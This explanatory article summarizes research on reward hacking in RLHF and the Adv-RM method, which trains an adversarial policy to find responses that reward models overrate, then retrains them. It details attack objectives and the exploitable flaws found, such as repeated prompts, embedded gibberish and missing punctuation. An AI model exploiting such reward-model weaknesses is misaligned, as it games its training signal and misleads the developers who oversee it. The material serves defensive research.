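# Adv-RM: adversarial training of reward models against reward hacking

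## Reward models and why optimizing them goes wrong

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes Adv-RM, a method for making reward models harder to exploit. A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to give any response to a prompt a single score, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Adv-RM trains another language model to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly, then retrains the reward model to score them lower.

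### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but people can usually tell which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. It starts from the SFT model, a language model that developers have already put through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the usual procedure the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks one. This yields a dataset $D$ of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_\ell$. The reward model $R_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, learns from them by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss:

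$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w)-R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the predicted chance that an annotator picks it is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training widens the gap on the pairs in the dataset. The loss does not determine the score of a response unlike any in $D$, called an out-of-distribution response.

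The second stage trains the policy $\pi_\phi$, the language model that will eventually answer users, to earn high scores:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\,y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

$P$ is the distribution of prompts, and the subtracted term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the policy writes exactly as the SFT model does, and large when it often writes things the SFT model almost never would. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the SFT model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe RLHF with these two formulas, and explain the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the responses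 on which the reward model was trained.

### Goodhart's law

The score is a proxy reward, which training optimizes in place of what people want. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a cleaning robot. Cleaning an office well normally takes a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may simply pour it down the drain. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy reward rises like this while true quality falls.

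*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, can occur when the measure is just the goal plus random noise. Choosing the highest scores then selects partly for noise, so the result is better than before but not as good as its score indicates. The extremal and adversarial variants matter more for reward models.

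In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is that the model learned a relationship that was only roughly right even where the data came from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the preference pairs, a reward model can learn that length is good, and no pair shows where that stops being true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and warns that the change tends to be sharp and come with little notice.

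In adversarial Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal collapses because of an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly legendary, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. They also describe a case close to RLHF, in which the person in charge gives the agent an incentive to raise the measure, and the agent's search for high scores then produces an extremal failure. The two variants therefore overlap, and whether an ordinary RLHF policy counts as an adversary is partly a matter of definition. The attacking model in Adv-RM clearly does, since its training rewards it for finding responses whose scores don't match their quality.

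### The rise and fall of true quality

Observing reward hacking requires measuring the true quality of responses throughout training, but human judgements are too expensive to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Many later studies reuse this design, including part of the Adv-RM work.

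The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fits

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})}$$

where $R$ is the gold reward relative to the SFT model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient above). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^{*}=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain is gone at $e\,d^{*}$, when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

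Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The same curve describes training methods that use preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a good fit when GPT-4's verdicts serve as the gold reward, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the evidence supports the curve's shape more than its exact formula.

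Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in gold reward to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the policy leaves the range of the proxy's training data. They noted that simple independent noise would slow the gold reward's rise but never reverse it. They did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models. The experiment also cannot detect errors in the gold reward model, which is itself a stand-in for people.

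### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty is the oldest defence, and almost everyone uses it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had little more effect than stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had no higher gold reward than policies trained without one. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the KL penalty can be expected to help at all depends on how often the SFT model's responses carry extreme reward errors. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. If the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no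 gain in true quality.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a response from the SFT model scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so that it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that does so once in a thousand responses raises the average score by at least about one point, with a KL divergence from the SFT model of roughly 0.013 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the policy instead scores above a million once in a million responses, the gain is the same but the divergence drops below 0.00003 nats. A penalty on KL divergence cannot prevent this kind of hack, because the same gain requires less divergence as the scores become more extreme.

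If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

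Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for token strings with high scores. The best string it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. These results are hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' curve, since light-tailed, independent errors should not lead to a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, and that responses with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavier tails. One way to search further is to train a policy to do it, as Adv-RM does.

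How much movement is safe also depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. They proved bounds of this form in a simplified model, and the formula fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of movement, which is a poor return on annotation. But their theorem assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the responses. Pairs chosen because they expose an error, like those in Adv-RM, fall outside it.

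Developers still optimize against learned reward models, but they limit how much. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon whose last stage is reinforcement learning against an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Stages with rewards that a program can verify mostly come earlier. The learned reward comes last because it is easy to game, and starting late shortens the time spent optimizing against it. The team also penalized long answers and kept complex instruction-following prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not score them reliably. The stage raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 83.1% to 89.1%. The caution seems warranted, because *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs of good and hacked responses and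 found severe failures in particular categories.

### Making the score harder to exploit

Another defence changes the reward itself. If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates should not be overrated by all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared ways of combining their scores. The plain mean offers limited protection, since one badly inflated score still raises it. More cautious rules take the lowest of the five scores, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the mean so that the policy receives less reward when the models disagree.

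When the policy sampled many responses and kept the one with the highest score, gold reward did not decline under the cautious rules, even at 12,500 samples. Under reinforcement learning, these rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this larger penalty markedly reduced performance.

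Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The accuracies of these models on held-out pairs from the training distribution differed by about a percentage point or less. They diverged on the outputs of optimization, where two reward models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles that varied the pretraining held up better than those that varied only the fine-tuning, as in Coste and colleagues' study, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the policy exploited errors that every member shared. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained for helpfulness fell into formulaic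 answer formats. Adv-RM has the same limit because it also relies on disagreement between reward models, though it uses the disagreement to find training examples.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the training data to counter artifacts, which are features such as length or bold type that go along with preferred responses whatever the prompt. If 80% of preferred responses are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens and ignoring the prompt. Robust reward model (RRM) training borrows responses from other prompts. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as a tie. Because borrowed responses can be just as long and neatly formatted, those features stop predicting the label. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. However, the borrowed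 responses are drawn at random, not selected because the reward model overrates them, so an error that only unusual text would trigger can survive the training.

The idea of searching for such errors is older than these methods. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that a learning system is in effect the adversary of its reward function, and that the system has the advantage because it adapts while the reward function stays fixed. They proposed making the reward function an agent too. It would search for situations that the system rates as high reward but a human labels as low, much as the two networks in a generative adversarial network train against each other. They added that the checking agent would have to be, in some sense, more powerful than the agent it checks.

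They did not build it, and Bukharin and colleagues consider the human labelling it requires expensive and difficult. The closest precedent they cite is a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, who adversarially trained a verifier on tasks such as school mathematics, where a simple rule can check the answer. Open-ended responses have no such rule, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model and treats a low score from it as the sign that a response is bad.

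## How the adversarial policy finds responses that a reward model overrates

Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model, called the adversarial policy, to find overrated responses. The policy learns to write responses that score high on the target reward model (RM), which is the one under attack, but low on a second RM, which stands in for a test of quality.

### The attack objective

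The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change the loss, and comparing raw scores from two reward models is meaningless. Adv-RM therefore first rescales each model's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $R_1(x,y)$ be the target reward model's rescaled score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $R_2(x,y)$ be the second reward model's.

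One option is to maximize ensemble disagreement, the spread of the scores, which for two models is proportional to $|R_1-R_2|$. The response must also clear a threshold, $R_1(x,y)>T(x)$, where $T(x)$ is the average score that the target RM gives to the SFT model's responses to that prompt. But an excellent response could meet both conditions, if both models score it highly and differ only about how highly. Bukharin and colleagues therefore replace the spread with $R_1-\lambda R_2$. The weight $\lambda$ is greater than 1, so lowering the second score pays more than raising the first. The adversarial policy's reward is

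$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a penalty large enough to make missing the threshold worse than clearing it. Below the threshold the reward still rises with $R_1$, which pushes the policy back up towards it.

The experiments used values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. A made-up example with $\lambda=10$, $T(x)=0$ and a penalty of 25 shows what each part of the reward does.

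| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Full reward | With $\lambda=1$ | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by the target RM | 1.5 | −2 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 21.5 |
| Good according to both | 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Bad according to both | −3 | −3 | −28 | −28 | 27 |

The full reward is much higher for the overrated response than for the second response, even though the target RM scores the second much higher. With $\lambda=1$ the two responses tie, so the policy has no reason to prefer the bad one to the very good one. Without the threshold, the policy gets the most reward by writing text that both models score very low, which exposes no error in the target RM.

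The paper's appendix gives $C$ as −25, which must be read as a penalty of 25. Substituting −25 directly into the formula would turn the penalty into a bonus, and the third response would receive a reward of 22, more than the overrated one. Even with a penalty of 25, a response that the second RM scores above 2.5 can clear the threshold and still receive a lower reward than one that narrowly misses it. This does little harm, because neither response is useful for the attack.

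### Training the policy and filtering its output

The adversarial policy starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It learns by REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an algorithm that Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, recommended for RLHF as a simpler alternative to the usual one, proximal policy optimization. RLOO treats a whole response as a single action. For each prompt the policy writes $k$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_k$, and its parameters move in the direction

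$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i|x)$$

The bracket compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above this average and less likely if it is below. The average omits the response's own reward to keep the gradient estimate unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

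Adv-RM uses four responses per prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the average reward of the other three. Suppose the rewards are 21.5, −1, −4.5 and −28. The weights are then 32.7, 2.7, −2 and −33.3, so the update mostly makes the overrated first response more likely and the last response, which is below the threshold, less likely. Over a training run in the synthetic setting described below, the target RM's score rose while the second RM's fell. The published objective has no KL penalty, which suits an attack meant to leave the range of ordinary responses.

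Only some of the policy's responses are successful attacks, so Bukharin and colleagues collect responses from the whole run and keep those that pass the threshold and have a z-score above 1.96 for $R_1-\lambda R_2$. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a response's value exceeds the mean for the SFT model's responses. If the SFT model's values follow a normal distribution, about one in forty of its responses would have a z-score above 1.96.

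With $\lambda=10$, $R_1-10R_2$ depends mostly on the second RM's score. If both scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the SFT model's responses, and are not negatively correlated, the cutoff for $R_1-10R_2$ lies between 17.6 and 19.7. A response with $R_1=1.5$ then passes only if its score from the second RM is below a threshold of about −1.6 to −1.8. In practice, the filter comes close to requiring only that the second RM's score be very low.

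### Disagreement as a sign of low quality

The method assumes that responses on which the reward models disagree are bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a synthetic setting, using the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. They relabelled an existing preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, with NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels. The two models differed only in the random seed that set the order of the data.

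Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with gold reward on responses from the SFT model (−0.05). The correlation was −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy, where disagreement accounted for about half of the variance in gold reward. The target RM's scores were similar in the two sets, so a difference in those scores is less likely to explain the result. Some of the contrast may be purely statistical, because the adversarial responses reach much higher disagreement and a correlation tends to be stronger when one of the quantities varies over a wider range.

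The paper uses one symbol for both the spread of the scores and $R_1-\lambda R_2$, so it is not entirely clear which of the two these correlations describe. The spread fits the first result better, because the weighted difference is mostly $-\lambda R_2$ and could be nearly unrelated to gold reward only if the second RM were almost useless on ordinary responses.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high and mostly noise when it is low. They therefore advise using it to find adversarial examples and not as a penalty during RLHF, which is how the ensemble methods of Coste and colleagues use it. The result supports using disagreement to find adversarial examples more directly than it supports rejecting the penalty. A penalty matters most when a policy has drifted far from the SFT model, and the correlation of −0.05 comes from responses that have not drifted.

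### Success in the synthetic setting

Reward models rank responses, so the standard criterion for a successful attack uses a pair. The target RM must score response $y_1$ above $y_2$ while the gold reward puts $y_2$ above $y_1$. Two responses of nearly equal quality can meet this criterion by chance. The strict criterion instead compares the adversarial response with the SFT model's average for the prompt. The target RM must score the response above that average, and its gold reward must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. The paper describes this as the bottom 5% of SFT scores, although in a normal distribution it would be the bottom 2.5%.

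Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with four other ways of producing bad responses with high scores. One was TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced to attack text classifiers. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones most influence the classifier's prediction, then swaps those for close synonyms until the prediction changes. On film reviews, changing only 6.1% of the words cut the accuracy of BERT, a leading language model of the time, from 90.9% to 13.6%. Another was StyleAdv, from *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021). It rewrites a text in another style, and its success rate against popular models of its day could exceed 90%. For the comparison with Adv-RM, a language model rewrote responses in five styles, including Shakespearean English and biblical prose.

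The third method takes a response written for a different prompt, as Liu and colleagues do in RRM training. The last method over-optimizes an ordinary policy by training it against the target RM for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best performance. The table gives success rates in percent over 128 prompts.

| Method | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
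|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimization | 8.3 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Responses from other prompts (RRM) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| StyleAdv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TextFooler | 9.6 | 0 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Adv-RM | 99.3 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |

The gap is very large, but TextFooler and StyleAdv were unlikely to do well on the strict criterion, which requires a very bad response. They were designed to preserve a text's meaning so that a human reader would still classify it correctly, and applying them to a good response usually produces another good one. Adv-RM also has an advantage because its second RM was trained on the gold model's labels, so a response with a very low $R_2$ is likely to have a low gold reward too.

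The other two comparisons are more informative about the target RM. It never overrated responses taken from other prompts, so irrelevance alone is not enough to mislead it. Over-optimizing an ordinary policy seldom produced overrated responses either. After three times the useful amount of training, that policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. It rarely exposed the errors that Adv-RM can find for nearly every prompt, because it was trained only to maximize the score and had no incentive to make its responses bad. The adversarial policy gets most of its reward from making its responses bad.

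Bukharin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and measured strict success. Without the filter, strict success fell from 92.9% to 73.3%, so most of the policy's responses were successful attacks even before selection. With equal weights on the two reward models, it fell to 16.4%. With no threshold, it was zero, as the example with $R_1=R_2=-3$ would suggest.

### Attacks on leading reward models

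The more important test targeted three of the best reward models available. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports a RewardBench score of 92.0 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the highest at the time of publication. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward later scored 93.8 and 93.9, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which had supplied the gold reward in the synthetic setting, was the second RM for attacks on the other two, and an unreleased NVIDIA model was the second RM for attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward itself. The adversarial policy again started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the largest target had more than forty times as many parameters as the policy.

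Nobody has a true gold reward for these models, so Bukharin and colleagues asked four human annotators to compare the responses in each pair without knowing which method had produced them, with 50 samples per method. They also used the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B as judges on 128 prompts. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. All figures below are percentages and use the standard criterion.

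| Target RM | Attack | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | TextFooler | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| | Over-optimization | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| | Over-optimization | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | TextFooler | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| | Over-optimization | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |

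Adv-RM has the highest success rate for every target and every judge, but its exact rates are less certain. The paper's introduction gives success rates over 80%, slightly more than the 79% that humans confirmed on the largest model. With about 50 samples, the standard errors for the 70B and 340B models are between 5 and 6 percentage points, too large to tell which of the two is more vulnerable. Even the 100% success rate against Skywork-Gemma is compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

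Human and language-model judges sometimes disagreed widely about whether an attack had succeeded. Humans confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may also fool language-model judges, which may therefore greatly underestimate Adv-RM's success. That could well explain this case, especially since the judge and the target are both Llama models and may share weaknesses. But language-model judges can also overestimate an attack's success. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of TextFooler's attacks on Skywork-Gemma, nearly three times the human figure.

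Later evidence also supports relying on the human ratings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with people on the outputs of adversarial attacks. Individual judges' scores had no consistent relation to human ratings, and averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear one. Those judges were assessing harmfulness rather than comparing quality, but in both cases attacks produce text unlike the text the judges are normally given.

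Each target had its own characteristic flaw:

- Skywork-Gemma 27B could give a high score to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- Llama-Nemotron 70B could reward long responses with gibberish in the middle.
- Nemotron-4 340B could give unexpectedly high scores to text without punctuation.

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. An answer without punctuation may still be correct and useful, and under the standard criterion it only has to be worse than the other response in the pair to count as a success. The human success rates therefore measure how often the target RM ranked a pair wrongly, not how bad the responses it preferred were.

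The attacks rarely carried over from one reward model to another. Bukharin and colleagues found some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The objective made transfer to Llama-Nemotron 70B unlikely, because that model served as the second RM for attacks on Skywork-Gemma and Nemotron-4 340B, and those attacks had to receive very low scores from it. A collection of attacks on one reward model is therefore a poor test of another, and developers need to run a separate search for each model.

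All three targets are now dated. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the harder successor to RewardBench, lists Skywork-Gemma 27B at 75.8 and a newer model less than a third of its size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 84.1. But the newer model is also easy to fool. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked it using reinforcement learning without a second RM. Their attacker writes a response, and a fixed mapping then replaces its tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) with others. In one version, the mapping is a random shuffle of the whole vocabulary. The target RM scores the resulting gibberish, and the attacker learns from that score alone. Adv-RM needs its second RM to steer the search towards bad responses, but this attack doesn't need one because the mapping already makes the text bad.

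With the shuffled vocabulary, the gibberish averaged a score of 43.8, against 17.5 for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. All 800 test responses outscored the corresponding GPT-5 answer. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the reward model does not overrate nonsense in general. Zhang and colleagues present their attack as going beyond Adv-RM, whose responses they describe as readable language. That contrast is less sharp because Adv-RM also planted gibberish in long responses to fool Llama-Nemotron 70B. Still, Adv-RM's attacker starts from a fluent chat model, so it is less likely to find errors that involve entirely unreadable text.

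## Retraining the reward model and testing it in RLHF

Adv-RM turns successful attacks into preference pairs and trains a new, "hardened" reward model on them. Bukharin and colleagues then ran RLHF against hardened reward models to test whether ordinary policies could still exploit them.

### Preference pairs without annotators

Bukharin and colleagues pair each adversarial response that passes the filter with one of the SFT model's responses to the same prompt. They label the SFT response as chosen and the adversarial response as rejected. To avoid presenting a poor answer as a good one, they use only SFT responses that the target RM scores above the SFT average for the prompt. With $T(x)$ again standing for that average, every pair satisfies

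$$T(x) < R_1(x,y_{\mathrm{SFT}}) < R_1(x,y_{\mathrm{adv}})$$

so the old reward model ranks every one of these pairs the wrong way round.

Nobody checks by hand that the adversarial response in each pair is actually worse. The evidence that the labels are correct is the attack's high success rate. But the near-perfect rate in the synthetic setting counts only the strongest of four attacks on each prompt, so pairs collected over a whole training run may contain more errors. Human annotators failed to confirm up to about a fifth of the attacks on the large reward models, though some of those cases may be ties rather than wrong labels. When the second RM mistakenly gives a good response a low score, the target RM learns the same mistake from the resulting pair.

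These pairs fill a gap in the human data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare most pairs of responses. They dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, which left 6,766 pairs for training. They also excluded judgements in which an annotator declared both responses invalid. The dataset therefore probably contains little of the gibberish or bare repetition that Adv-RM finds.

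Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 adversarial pairs, which then make up 13% of the enlarged dataset, and train a new reward model from scratch with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The strength with which a pair changes the model during training is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_\ell)-R_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

This weight is 0.88 if the model scores the rejected response two points higher than the chosen one, and 0.12 if it scores the chosen response two points higher. The adversarial pairs therefore strongly correct the new model if it begins to develop the old flaw, but have much less influence once it ranks them properly.

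### How many pairs and how many rounds

The retrained reward model might have other flaws, so Bukharin and colleagues attacked it too. They added the new successful attacks to the enlarged dataset and trained another reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer succeeded. Two rounds also gave the best policies in RLHF, and further rounds brought minimal gain.

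In the synthetic setting, the final policy performed best with around 1,000 adversarial pairs per round and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the pairs are too similar to one another. This fits the attack's use of reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on whichever trick earns the most reward. If most of the rejected responses lacked punctuation, for example, a reward model could learn to reward punctuation instead of quality.

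They did not test this guess, and the smaller share of original pairs could also be the cause. Adding 5,000 adversarial pairs would reduce the original pairs to 58% of the data, and the model learns to tell a good answer from a slightly better one only from the original pairs. Combining attacks from several adversarial policies would help separate the two explanations, because a more varied set of 5,000 pairs should do less harm if lack of variety is the problem.

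### RLHF against the hardened reward model

The RLHF experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting point for both the reward models and the policies, and trained the policies with RLOO. In the synthetic setting, the gold model also measured the quality of the trained policies. In the real-data setting, the reward models learned from the human preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, and Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward judged the policies' responses to 128 held-out prompts.

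Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with plain RLHF and three other defences. Two were reward model ensembles. One used the mean score, and the other subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, choosing the multiple from 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The third was RRM, for which they tried two, three and five times as many pairs with borrowed responses as there were pairs in the original dataset. By comparison, 1,000 adversarial pairs amount to only 15% of that dataset.

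In the synthetic setting, policies trained against the retrained reward model matched or outperformed every baseline. They showed minimal reward hacking and little tendency to gain reward by writing longer answers. Their peak gold reward was only slightly higher than under plain RLHF. Most of the benefit came later in training, when their gold reward declined less.

In this setting, a policy trained without Adv-RM performed best after about 50 training steps, and a developer who stopped there would lose little compared with using Adv-RM. But finding the best step requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which the experiment had in its gold model and real projects usually lack. Adv-RM is more useful when developers can't identify that step, because its reward model tolerates too much training.

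With real preferences, Adv-RM again gave the most stable training. According to the results section, it improved on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as plain RLHF. The introduction gives only the upper figure, three times as many steps without reward hacking. RRM was a strong baseline but clearly less stable than Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers could combine the two methods.

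The size of these advantages is hard to determine. The paper presents the RLHF results mainly as curves, and it reports variation over three random seeds only for the synthetic setting. Its list of training settings also omits the coefficient of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues found that a large enough penalty can prevent reward hacking by itself, so a weakly penalized baseline would make any other defence look better.

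No human judged the trained policies, and two of the three judges have known weaknesses. Llama 405B had recognized far fewer of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward than people did. Another judge was the attacked model itself, which NVIDIA had trained only on HelpSteer2 data, the same source as the reward models in the experiment. A policy could therefore exploit an error that this judge shares with the reward model without lowering its score. This could happen with any of the methods, so it doesn't clearly favour Adv-RM, but it makes the curves a less reliable record of when reward hacking began.

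### Accuracy on ordinary comparisons

Adversarial training could have made the reward model worse at judging ordinary responses. RewardBench tests this with 2,985 comparisons in four categories, and its overall score is the mean of the four category scores. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Category | Conventional training | Adv-RM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.1 | −1.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 61.2 | 64.0 | +2.9 |
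| Safety | 85.4 | 85.1 | −0.3 |
| Reasoning | 89.4 | 90.7 | +1.3 |
| Overall | 83.3 | 84.0 | +0.7 |

The overall gain is about as large as Chat-Hard's contribution, because the other three changes nearly cancel. Chat-Hard compares a good response with a better one, while Chat compares a good response with a bad one. The conventional model had little room to improve on Chat, where training on very bad responses might otherwise have seemed more likely to help. The drop in Chat corresponds to four of its 358 comparisons, and the rise in Chat-Hard to 13 of 456.

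Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep. Differences of this size could easily come from that selection or from chance. The scores are good evidence that adversarial training did not seriously reduce ordinary accuracy, but weak evidence that it improved accuracy.

### What the extra training costs

Adv-RM takes about three times as much computation as plain RLHF. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 A100 hours. Training a policy, whether adversarial or ordinary, takes about 12 hours on sixteen A100s, or 192 A100 hours. The published totals match the following numbers of training runs.

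| Training run | A100 hours each | Runs in plain RLHF | Runs in Adv-RM, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| Adversarial policy | 192 | 0 | 2 |
| Final policy | 192 | 1 | 1 |
| Total A100 hours | | 224 | 672 |

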